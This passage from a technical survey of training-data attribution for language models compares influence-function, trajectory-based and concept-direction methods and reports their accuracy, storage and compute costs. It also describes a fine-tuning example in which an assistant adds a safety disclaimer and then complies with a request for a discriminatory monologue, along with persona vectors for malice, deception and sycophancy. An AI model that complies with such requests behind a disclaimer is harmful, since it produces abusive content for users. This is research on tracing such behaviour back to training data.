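The most accurate index in the table reaches 87% of EK-FAC's LDS and answers about 250 times faster. Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF at f = 4 without compressing the stored gradients to a few products. This version had an LDS of 0.388, almost equal to EK-FAC's, and answered the queries in 26 minutes, but its index took up 2,298 GiB. Most of the accuracy that the smaller indexes lose can therefore be recovered by using more disk space.

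LoRIF's advantage is clearest when storage is limited. With c = 1, it nearly matches LoGra's LDS of 0.214 in about a ninth of the space. With c = 32, it is more accurate than LoGra but slower to query, and it takes 6 hours to prepare instead of 37 minutes. The gradient dot product stores as much data as LoGra but leaves out the curvature, which lowers the LDS from 0.312 to 0.058. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which uses no gradients, gave an LDS of only 0.01.

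In the test that removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024, the average rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. Both figures use scores averaged over the 50 models trained on the full set. An evaluator has only one model to examine, so they would probably see a lower correlation.

Li and colleagues also removed larger groups from the full training set for ten queries and measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. Removing the highest-ranked 25% raised perplexity by 13.1 with LoRIF's ranking and 12.7 with LoGra's. When they removed only the top 128 examples, the difference was too small to tell the methods apart.

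### Results on larger models

Li and colleagues indexed 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. They used 1,000 answers from each model as queries. The two models' tail-patch scores are not comparable because the extra training step used a different number of examples for each model.

| Model | Method | Tail-patch score | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
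| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra, f = 128 | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, f = 128 | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, f = 16 | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra, f = 512 | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, f = 256 | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, f = 64 | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

LoRIF used c = 1 throughout. On OLMo-3-7B, it could come close to LoGra's score with a twentieth of the storage, or nearly double that score with less than half the storage. A wait of 36 seconds would suit an evaluator who chooses each query after seeing the last result. Running one query instead of 1,000 would not shorten the wait much where loading takes most of the time.

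Preparation took 68 to 72 hours on one H200 for OLMo-3-7B, and 180 to 200 hours on two H200s for Apertus-70B. Computing gradients took nearly all of this time. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF at f = 16 took four hours longer to prepare than LoGra, and would recover that time after 46 batches of 1,000 queries. The most accurate index on Apertus-70B would need 295 batches to recover its extra preparation time.

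Running many queries can also reveal a training example that would not stand out from any one query. For OLMo-3-7B, both LoGra and LoRIF ranked the same example first for many queries on sensitive subjects. In this example, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue under a fictional pretext, and the assistant thinks about safety, adds a disclaimer and then complies. The queries had little surface resemblance to it. One was about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and another about a legal negligence case. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and then comply. They did not retrain the model without the example, so this remains a hypothesis.

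Both large tests cover only supervised fine-tuning data, with each example cut to 1,024 or 512 tokens. Li and colleagues leave tests on full pretraining corpora to future work.

### Storing one gradient per group

An evaluator who only needs to know which source or kind of data caused a behaviour can store much less. *Generalized group data attribution* (GGDA), a method from Ley and colleagues, gives each group of examples one score. The gradient of a summed loss is the sum of the individual gradients, so a single backward pass over a batch gives the group's gradient without separating the examples. The index then holds one entry per group. With groups of 64, the 575 GiB index for GPT-2 small would shrink to 9 GiB.

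Ley and colleagues report speedups of 10 to 50 times over scoring individual examples, with some loss of accuracy. Every training text still has to pass through the model, and the speedup comes from handling fewer gradients afterwards. It applies to both influence functions and TRAK.

The groups have to be chosen before the software builds the index, and each should contain similar examples. If one example strongly supports a harmful answer and the other 63 oppose it, their gradients can cancel, giving the group a low score. An evaluator can then score the individual members of the highest-ranked groups, but this won't find a harmful example in a low-scoring group.

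### Throughput and memory of the software

Quirke and colleagues tested how large a model Bergson and Kronfluence, an older library for influence functions, could each handle on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. For a plain gradient comparison, the largest model had 72 billion parameters with Bergson and 32 billion with Kronfluence. For EK-FAC, the largest had 14 billion with both libraries. In a separate accuracy test on GPT-2, Bergson's EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.257, and its version of TrackStar, which compresses the gradients, had 0.184.

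The dattri-LLM library (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to models with 110 billion parameters. It can store a layer's gradient without losing information, either as a full matrix or as the separate inputs xₜ and output gradients δₜ for every token. For a 3,072 × 768 layer, the separate vectors take less space than the matrix only when the text is shorter than 614 tokens. Compressing each vector to 64 numbers first lowers that threshold to 32 tokens. For each layer and operation, dattri-LLM estimates which form needs less arithmetic and uses that one.

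Liu and colleagues measured throughput on four H200 GPUs, using Qwen models and 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each. The table gives training sequences per second, and a dash means the run did not fit in memory. LogIX is the library that Choe and colleagues released with LoGra.

| Parameters | dattri-LLM, dot product | Bergson, dot product | dattri-LLM, EK-FAC | LogIX, EK-FAC | Bergson, EK-FAC |
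|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 69 | 337 | 50 | 2.9 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 43 | 116 | 26 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 50 | 25 | 39 | 12 | – |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 | – | – |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | – | – |

On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Its lead over Bergson and Kronfluence on EK-FAC was much larger, but those two libraries used full-size curvature factors, while dattri-LLM and LogIX compressed each side of a layer to 64 numbers. In a test on a 410-million-parameter model with the same batch size and no compression, EK-FAC took 223 seconds in dattri-LLM, 278 in Bergson and 347 in Kronfluence. Bergson was slightly faster for plain comparisons of compressed gradients, taking 39 seconds to dattri-LLM's 41.

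Compression also accounts for most of the difference in memory. For EK-FAC on a three-billion-parameter model, processing one example at a time, dattri-LLM used 13 gigabytes and LogIX used 8, compared with 74 for Kronfluence and 91 for Bergson. At 110 billion parameters, dattri-LLM needed an estimated 476 gigabytes across the four GPUs. Bergson needed less for the plain gradient comparison (354 gigabytes) but could not run EK-FAC at that size.

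### An index for a whole pretraining corpus

The largest index described here, built by Chang and colleagues, takes up 87 terabytes and covers 160 billion tokens. Choe and colleagues estimate that a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, would be enough to index more than 100 billion tokens with LoGra. Current models train on far more text. Llama 3, for instance, used 15 trillion tokens. The table scales the reported indexes up to 15 trillion tokens, assuming that storage grows in proportion to the data and that LoRIF's examples are each 1,024 tokens long.

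| Index | Reported size | Size for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LoGra, 8 billion parameters | 3.5 TB for 1 billion tokens | 53 petabytes |
| TrackStar, 8 billion parameters | 87 TB for 160 billion tokens | 8 petabytes |
| LoRIF, f = 16, 7 billion parameters | 647 GiB for 2.2 million examples | 4.6 petabytes |
| LoRIF, f = 128, 7 billion parameters | 81 GiB for 2.2 million examples | 0.6 petabytes |

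Computing the gradients would also be expensive. At LoGra's reported speed for an eight-billion-parameter model, processing 15 trillion tokens would take about 890,000 A100-hours, or $3.5 million at $4 an hour. For a 110-billion-parameter model, the throughput Liu and colleagues measured for plain gradient comparisons implies about 4.7 million H200-hours. Their short test includes some fixed start-up work, so a long run might be somewhat faster. A developer with 10,000 H200s would need about three weeks for each checkpoint.

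Reading TrackStar's 8-petabyte index would take 13 days on a single drive at 7 gigabytes per second, or about 19 minutes on a thousand drives in parallel. Reading the smallest LoRIF index would take a minute and a half on a thousand drives, which is still much too long for run-time use.

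## Recording influence during training

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it scores a training example the same way whether it appeared in the first training step or the last. *Trajectory-based* methods follow the training run, so they can account for when an example appeared, how high the learning rate was at the time and what training came afterwards. They require the developer to save information from the run or repeat the run.

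### TracIn

Suppose each training step uses a batch of B examples and a learning rate η_t:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (η_t/B) Σ_{z in batch t} ∇L(z; θ_t).

If the step is small, each example in the batch lowers the query's loss by roughly η_t/B times the dot product of its gradient and the query's. *TracIn*, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these contributions:

τᵢ(q) = Σ_{t : zᵢ in batch t} (η_t/B) ∇L(q; θ_t) · ∇L(zᵢ; θ_t).

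TracIn's exact sum needs the parameters from every training step. The practical version saves C checkpoints and, at each one, takes the dot product of the query's gradient with the gradient of each of the N training examples. This requires C passes over the training data. If the software stores the training gradients in compressed form, a new query takes C query gradients and C × N dot products. Otherwise, each new query requires all C passes again. TracIn needs no curvature matrix and does not assume that training reached a minimum.

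However, TracIn ignores how later training changes each example's contribution. Take a model with one parameter, a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature of 1. Each later step halves any shift an example caused in the parameter, so only 0.1% of it remains after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% would remain, but TracIn would give the example the same credit in both cases. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, therefore call TracIn's connection to the effect of removing data unclear. They add that TracIn has worked well for finding mislabelled examples and choosing fine-tuning data.

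### SOURCE

A more faithful method has to follow each shift to the end of training. If H_t is the Hessian of the batch loss at step t, a small shift δ in the parameters becomes (I − η_t H_t) δ one step later. Removing zᵢ from step k of a T-step run therefore changes the final parameters by about

(η_k/B) (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{k+1} H_{k+1}) ∇L(zᵢ; θ_k).

Researchers call this calculation *unrolling*. Hara and colleagues used it in 2019 in a method named SGD-influence, after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain form of training shown above. A direct implementation stores the parameters from every step. As far as Bae and colleagues knew in 2024, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to had 300,000 parameters.

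Their own method, *SOURCE*, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Let s be the learning rate times the number of steps in a segment. In a direction with curvature σ, the segment preserves a share e^(−sσ) of any earlier shift. The examples used within the segment produce shifts proportional to their gradients times

(1 − e^(−sσ)) / σ.

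In steep directions this expression is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. In flat directions it is close to s, because the segment ends before the parameters can move further. With s = 10 and σ = 0.01, the expression equals 9.5. An influence function would use 100 without damping and 9.1 with a damping of λ = 1/s. An influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the length of training suggests how much damping to apply.

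SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints, and Bae and colleagues used at most six. It fits EK-FAC and computes the training gradients at each checkpoint, so with C checkpoints it takes C times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A variant first averages the parameters within each segment of training, so its computation grows with the number of segments instead. SOURCE does not assume that training converged, and it can attribute behaviour to an earlier training stage on a different dataset. It assumes that gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within a segment and vary independently from step to step.

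In tests on regression, image classification and text classification, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions when each method used a single training run. Its advantage was largest for models that had not converged or were trained in two stages. In those cases, SOURCE with one run usually had a higher LDS than the other methods did with their scores averaged over ten runs.

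### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates exactly through the whole training run. It gives each training example a weight wᵢ, normally 1, which makes the final model's output on a query a function f(w). The derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ predicts the effect of removing example i.

MAGIC finds these derivatives for all the training examples at once by working backwards through training. It starts with the query's gradient at the final parameters. At each step, it calculates how much each example in the batch affected the query, and then how the query depends on the parameters and optimiser state before that step. An example's score is the sum of its effects over all the steps. The method doesn't approximate the curvature or require training to have reached a minimum.

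The backward calculation needs the model's state at every training step. For a run of T steps, the REPLAY algorithm keeps only about log T of these states in memory and recomputes the others, which takes T + T log T training steps in total. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The developer must also record the data order and random choices so that the software can repeat the run exactly.

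For one query on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But MAGIC has to be rerun for each new query, whereas the computing time for the other two hardly grows with more queries. MAGIC therefore suits a single audit much better than repeated queries.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by removing a random 1% of the data and retraining with the same random choices. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on the image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the older methods. On Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with an adapter, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97 and the older methods did no better than chance. Fixing the random choices removes the noise that makes ordinary leave-one-out require so much computation, and the result describes the one model under examination. Accuracy falls when more data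 is removed, because a derivative describes only small changes.

Training must also be *smooth*, meaning that a slight change in the weights wᵢ changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and a developer may have to modify them. A simpler remedy is to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but MAGIC then gives no scores for the data used in those steps.

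Because the career-advice query is a single weighted sum over 440 answers, MAGIC would need only one backward calculation for it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, which uses the same property to reduce the computation for separate queries. SPELL runs MAGIC on a few weighted mixtures of the queries and estimates each query's scores from the results.

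For 500 queries and 50 mixtures, SPELL had an LDS of 0.34 on an image classifier and 0.39 on a small language model. Doubling the number of mixtures raised these scores to 0.45 and 0.55, while running MAGIC on all 500 queries gave 0.91 and 0.995. Each mixture needs an additional forward pass through training, which somewhat reduces SPELL's saving.

### Exact derivatives over long runs

The models in these tests trained for a short time or started from pretrained weights. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on a language model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch for 30,518 steps, half on web text and half on arithmetic. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step backwards. Over the whole run, that multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, while 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting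 the size of the derivative kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22 in two runs, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

Short windows worked much better. On a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues scored only the data from the 100 steps after a saved checkpoint. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four such windows, taken before, during and after the model learned a new kind of problem. A 400-step window on the smaller model had an LDS of −0.08, although the batches were also smaller.

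Even an accurate ranking of text blocks applied only to the training run that produced it. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between rankings of the same blocks was at most 0.09. Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers deleted all of these examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Scores for kinds of data are therefore more useful to a developer choosing data for a future run, while an evaluator explaining one existing model can use individual scores within a short window.

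### AdamW-influence and the sources of error

SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with *AdamW*, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses both to compute the next step. Removing an example changes these averages, which affects later steps in ways that SGD-influence misses. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *AdamW-influence*, which tracks the changes in the parameters and both averages together.

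The evaluation compared predictions with the effect of removing one example from its original batch and repeating the rest of the run. On GPT-2, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rank correlation was 0.84 for AdamW-influence and 0.48 for SGD-influence. On Llama 3.2-1B, the highest correlations were 0.67 and 0.33, respectively.

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of trajectory-based methods into three kinds:

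- *Configuration errors* arise when the formula does not match the actual training setup. The wrong optimiser is the most important cause.
- *Algorithmic errors* come from approximations, mainly the assumption that a small change in the data has a proportional effect.
- *System errors* come from rounding and from GPUs that give slightly different results each time. They are comparatively small, and retraining has them too.

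Once the formula matches the optimiser, most of the remaining error comes from assuming that effects are proportional. This error grows with the learning rate. When the learning rate for Llama 3.2-1B rose from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶, the correlation for AdamW-influence fell from 0.67 to 0.28. The error also grows with the number of steps that follow the example, so scores for data from the end of a run are more reliable than scores for data from the beginning.

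Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error on two small image classifiers, and the formula requires only one extra curvature calculation per step. If it works equally well on language models, an evaluator could use it to identify which scores to ignore.

AdamW-influence needs each example's gradient at the training step that used it, along with the optimiser's two averages. The software can work backwards through these records once, before any query arrives, and store a vector for each example to compare later with any query's gradient. This requires a square matrix with one row for each parameter, so it is practical only for a small sample of the parameters. Alternatively, the software can carry each query's gradient backwards through the records and use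 all the parameters, but the work then grows with the number of queries.

### A comparison on three language models

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B. They trained each model on 512 sequences of 128 tokens, in 16 steps of 32 sequences. They removed 50 random sequences one at a time, repeated the training, and measured the change in loss on 64 held-out queries. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured changes, and the time, excluding training, to score all 64 queries on one B200 GPU. A dash means the method ran out of GPU memory or disk space.

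| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845, 1,137 s | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833, 1,265 s | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773, 846 s | 0.275, 28,026 s | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 parameters per layer | 0.762, 28 s | 0.639, 103 s | 0.633, 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, 512 parameters per layer | 0.680, 10 s | 0.526, 51 s | 0.437, 73 s |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.664, 17 s | 0.434, 447 s | 0.402, 3,444 s |
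| TrackStar | 0.523, 34 s | 0.332, 289 s | 0.374, 368 s |

The two versions of AdamW-influence that sample the parameters average the scores from ten different samples. Sampling 8,192 parameters per layer was 40 times faster than using all the parameters of GPT-2 and lost less than a tenth of the correlation. On OLMo-3-7B, it was more accurate than EK-FAC and 20 times faster. AdamW-influence and MAGIC performed too similarly on GPT-2 to say which is better, since each model had only one original training run.

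The test suits methods that follow the training trajectory, because it uses only 16 steps and a learning rate of at most 10⁻⁵. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the correlations could be far lower over thousands of steps. Memory is also a constraint, since the sampled version needed 138 gigabytes of GPU memory for OLMo-3-7B.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Data Shapley normally requires thousands of retraining runs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids them by calculating Shapley values for each training step and adding them up. At each step, the method divides the fall in the query's loss among the examples in the batch. If the step is small, the examples' effects add up, so each example's Shapley value is its term in the TracIn sum. A second-order version includes interactions between examples, so near-identical examples in a batch share the credit.

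Calculating a separate gradient for every example would make training much slower. Wang and colleagues found a way to get the dot products without forming the gradients. Like LoGra, their method uses the fact that a token's gradient in a linear layer is δxᵀ, the output gradient times the input. For two tokens, the dot product of the gradients is

⟨δ₁x₁ᵀ, δ₂x₂ᵀ⟩ = (x₁ · x₂)(δ₁ · δ₂).

For a 3,072 × 768 layer, computing a gradient dot product this way takes about 3,840 multiplications, whereas each full gradient has 2.36 million entries. For longer texts, the software adds up the products for every pair of tokens, so the method saves less arithmetic as texts get longer. Ordinary training already computes x and δ. The researchers add the query to each training batch so that one backward pass gives all the dot products, but they leave the query out of the parameter update.

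In tests that trained GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large collection of English text, using one A100 GPU, the first-order version ran almost as fast as ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than calculating each example's gradient separately. Over a single training step, the first-order estimate of the change in loss was generally off by less than 10%, and the second-order estimate by less than 4%.

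The scores found related texts that a word search missed. One test used queries that covered a similar topic to a training text but shared few words with it. On average, the original text ranked about 146th of some 320,000 with the first-order version, 292nd with an influence function and 20,917th with a standard word search. Wang and colleagues also removed the roughly 16% of training texts whose scores marked them as harmful and trained a new model on the rest, which needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss.

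The main limitation, noted in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), is that the developer must choose the queries before training starts. An evaluator who discovered the career-advice model's harmful answers after training would be too late to include them as queries. The developer could repeat the fine-tuning with the query included, since it takes only about 370 steps. For a long pretraining run, Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from them, much as the practical version of TracIn does.

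The low overhead also depends on using few query texts. Adding all 440 answers from the career-advice test to a batch of 16 examples would make each step process about 28 times as much text. The shortcut works only for plain gradient descent, which Wang and colleagues use as a stand-in for Adam-type optimisers. This substitution introduces the mismatch that Deng and colleagues identified as the largest configuration error.

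### Reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, an agent produces its own training data by acting and receiving rewards. Removing one early record could change every record the agent collects afterwards, so leave-one-out would require rerunning the whole process. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, works in rounds, each time collecting a new buffer of records and then updating the agent on them.

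*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes an agent's behaviour one training round at a time. It compares the gradient of each record in the latest buffer with the gradient of a target, either a particular action or the agent's expected reward. This resembles TracIn at a single checkpoint. The method can show which recent records made an action more likely, but not which earlier experiences led the agent to collect those records. Filtering out records with harmful scores before each update sped up learning and raised rewards in standard control tasks and in the fine-tuning of language models.

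### Forward-only attribution

All the methods described so far need a backward pass for each query. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) replaces it with two forward passes.

They start from the finished model, θ*, and give one training example b slightly more weight in the loss, adding (ε/N) L(b; θ). They then run a few hundred steps of gradient descent. Near θ*, each step changes the accumulated shift Δ⁺ according to

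Δ⁺_{t+1} = (I − ηH_λ) Δ⁺_t − η (ε/N) ∇L(b; θ*),

where H_λ is the damped Hessian. Starting from zero, T steps add up to

Δ⁺_T = −(ε/N) η [ I + (I − ηH_λ) + … + (I − ηH_λ)^(T−1) ] ∇L(b; θ*).

With a suitable step size, η times the bracket approaches H_λ⁻¹. The shift is then −(ε/N) H_λ⁻¹ ∇L(b; θ*), the same parameter change as in the influence function. Giving b slightly less weight produces an almost exactly opposite shift, Δ⁻.

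To score b for a query, the software measures the query's loss with each shift applied:

s(b, q) = [ L(q; θ* + Δ⁺) − L(q; θ* + Δ⁻) ] / (2ε/N) ≈ −∇L(q; θ*)ᵀ H_λ⁻¹ ∇L(b; θ*).

Subtracting the two losses cancels the unchanged loss and the largest part of the approximation error. For example, the earlier model fits one parameter to 1, 2, 3 and 6. With ε/N = 0.01 and no damping, raising the weight of the 6 moves the parameter from 3 to about 3.03, and lowering it moves the parameter to about 2.97. The loss on the query 10 is then 24.29 or 24.71 respectively, so the score is −0.42/0.02 = −21. Multiplying by −1/4 to represent removal gives 5.25, which matches the influence function's result.

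For one training example, inference takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction, as Ma and Nyarko say, but scoring Q queries against N examples takes 2 × Q × N forward passes. A single answer from the career-advice model would need 11,800 passes. The software also has to store a shift as large as an uncompressed gradient for each example, or two shifts if it stores both directions. Ma and Nyarko offer a variant that needs less computation because it reverses Δ⁺ instead of calculating Δ⁻, but it is more biased.

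Once the shifts are on disk, the software could get nearly the same scores faster by computing the query's gradient once and taking its dot product with every shift. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, so this method takes less compute with as few as two training examples. The forward-only readout is useful mainly where the serving software cannot run a backward pass.

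The evidence for its accuracy is also limited. Ma and Nyarko tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier with 110,000 parameters. Its LDS of 0.49 matched or exceeded those of the other methods they compared, but its leave-one-out correlation was only 0.022. They compared costs by counting operations and did not report running times.

The method could still be practical when there are only a few *sources* of data, each with a single shift. A developer might want to know how much one publisher's data influenced an answer, as Ma and Nyarko suggest, or how much each of five fine-tuning datasets did. Five sources require ten forward passes per answer, which is feasible for a sample of answers. If the shifts affect only a low-rank adapter, they take little space, and some serving software can already switch adapters between requests.

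For a short fine-tuning run, however, retraining without each source is better. In the digit experiment, accuracy levelled off after about 200 simulated steps, so two shifts for each of five sources would take about 2,000 steps. Retraining the career-advice model five times would take at most 1,850 steps and would measure the effect of removal directly. Forward-only attribution therefore makes most sense for a few large sources in a long pretraining run, where a few hundred steps per source take far less compute than retraining. Nobody has yet shown that it is accurate at that scale.

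## Scoring training data against concepts inside the model

An influence function ranks training examples by their estimated effect on a particular text, and every word of that text affects the ranking. If a model answers a question about revenge by recommending a weapon and mentions identity checks and speech laws, the top-ranked examples may be about law. An evaluator who wants to know what made the model malicious can instead score the training data against a *concept direction*, a vector in the model's internal activations that represents a trait or idea. The simplest such score requires one forward pass per training example and no gradients.

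### Finding a concept direction

Each layer of a language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, called the token's *activation*. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the list has 3,584 numbers. We write a(x, y) for the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of an answer y to a prompt x. If v is a concept direction, the dot product v · a(x, y) measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept.

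A *linear probe* finds v from labelled examples. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had a 32-billion-parameter model write answers that strongly showed a behaviour and answers that strongly avoided it. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two sets by their activations. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept direction v.

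A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Their software automatically generates prompts that bring out opposing traits, as *From Stories to Features* (2026) explains. The model answers these prompts, and the persona vector is a difference of averages:

v = (average of a(x, y) over answers with the trait) − (average over answers without it).

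*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) constructs vectors for deception and sycophancy in the same way. Calculating the difference requires no training, and one vector may work for several versions of a model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these vectors form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training.

Both methods need a trait chosen in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation a into a longer list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

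a ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ.

Each vector dⱼ is the direction of one *feature*. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which zⱼ is large.

An SAE takes more computation to prepare because it learns from the activations of many texts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs can work well with much less data than developers usually use, but that separate training runs need more data before they reliably find the same features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that, without further assumptions, an SAE cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. A simple difference of averages can detect a known concept better than SAE features can.

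All these methods assume a single direction can represent the concept. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) points out that a model may encode a concept in a way that no linear classifier can separate. Even when a classifier works, its direction may mix the concept with others that often accompany it. For example, a direction for harmful advice might also respond to a confident tone, and so give high scores to confident but harmless training examples.

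### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues combined concept directions with influence functions in February 2026. *Concept Influence* keeps the influence-function formula but replaces the gradient of the test answer's loss with the gradient of the concept's activation on that answer,

f_v(q; θ) = v · a(q; θ).

The score of training example z is then

τ(z) = −∇f_v(q; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ).

With the minus sign, a positive score means the example strengthens the concept. The method still needs a test answer q, because the concept's activation has to be measured on some text. It also needs all the training gradients and the curvature, so it takes as much computation as an influence function.

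Kowal and colleagues put the revenge question to a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned on extreme and biased opinions, then grouped the training examples by SAE feature to see which subjects ranked highest. The top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and food when they used the influence function, but slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when they used Concept Influence. The Concept Influence features came mainly from the misaligned training examples. A persona vector incorporates a contrast between answers with and without the trait, much as Paulo and colleagues' career-advice query did.

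The concept's activation at layer 20 depends only on the parameters up to that layer, so Concept Influence does not measure changes in later layers, where Grosse and colleagues also found influence.

### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues derive two much faster scores by simplifying the formula in four steps. Let J_q and J_z be the matrices of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters, for the query and the training example respectively. Let g_z be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its activation. By the chain rule, ∇f_v = J_qᵀ v and, for the parameters that affect this layer, the training gradient is J_zᵀ g_z.

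**Set the Hessian to the identity.** The score becomes

τ(z) ≈ −vᵀ J_q J_zᵀ g_z.

This discards the curvature, which greatly reduced accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small.

**Drop the product of the Jacobians.** J_q J_zᵀ is a square matrix with one row for each number in the activation. It describes how far a parameter change that alters the model's activation on the training example also alters its activation on the query. Replacing it with the identity gives

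τ(z) ≈ −v · g_z.

The formula no longer includes the query. If fitting a maths problem changes parameters that have little effect on answers about revenge, the Jacobian product is close to zero and the maths problem should get little credit for those answers. The simplified score instead assumes that every change carries over fully to the query.

**Replace the loss gradient with a difference of activations.** The vector −g_z points in the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the gap between the activation on the training answer y and the activation on y′, the answer that the model would write to the same prompt:

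τ(z) ≈ v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

This is the *projection difference*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used to find training data that would give a model an unwanted persona. It needs no backward pass, but it treats every difference between the two answers alike, whether or not that difference affects how well the model predicts the training answer. The derivation assumes that a large loss gradient goes with a large gap in activations, and it gives no bound on the error.

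**Drop the model's own answer.** The result is the *vector filter*,

τ(z) ≈ v · a(x, y).

The vector filter ignores what the model already does. Suppose a training answer has a projection of 2.5 onto the evil direction, and the model's own answer to that prompt has a projection of 2.4. Training on it would change little. A second training answer has a projection of only 1.0, but the model's own answer has −0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher because 2.5 is greater than 1.0. Ranking by projection difference puts the second example higher, because its difference is 1.5 and the first example's is 0.1.

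### How much time this saves

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples. The last column of the table assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| Method | Work for each training example | 1,000 examples | One million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | A gradient | 1,161 s | 13.4 days |
| Concept Influence | A gradient | 1,170 s | 13.5 days |
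| Projection difference | Writing an answer, then activations for two answers | 142 s | 39 hours |
| Vector filter | Activations for one answer | 57 s | 16 hours |

The times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which only the two gradient methods need. Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC run on about 25,000 examples took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs, including fitting the curvature, which used most of the compute.

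Part of the 20-fold gap probably comes from the software, since a gradient takes only about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Kowal and colleagues processed gradients one example at a time with a general-purpose curvature library, so a faster library such as dattri-LLM might narrow the gap.

The saving is larger for repeated queries. An evaluator can store the average activation of every training answer at one layer and reuse it for any trait. At 3,584 numbers per example and two bytes per number, a million examples take about 7 gigabytes, which a fast drive reads in a second. Scoring each example against a new direction then takes one dot product. If the activations come from the model before fine-tuning, they remain valid when the developer fine-tunes that model again.

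The model already computes its activations as it writes, so checking an answer for a trait adds only a few thousand multiplications. The operator can rank the training data for each trait beforehand and look up the ranking when the trait appears. However, the vector filter and the projection difference do not depend on the query, so every malicious answer would lead to the same list of training examples. From that list, the operator would learn which data express malice, but not why the model gave a particular answer.

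### Tests on deliberately misaligned data

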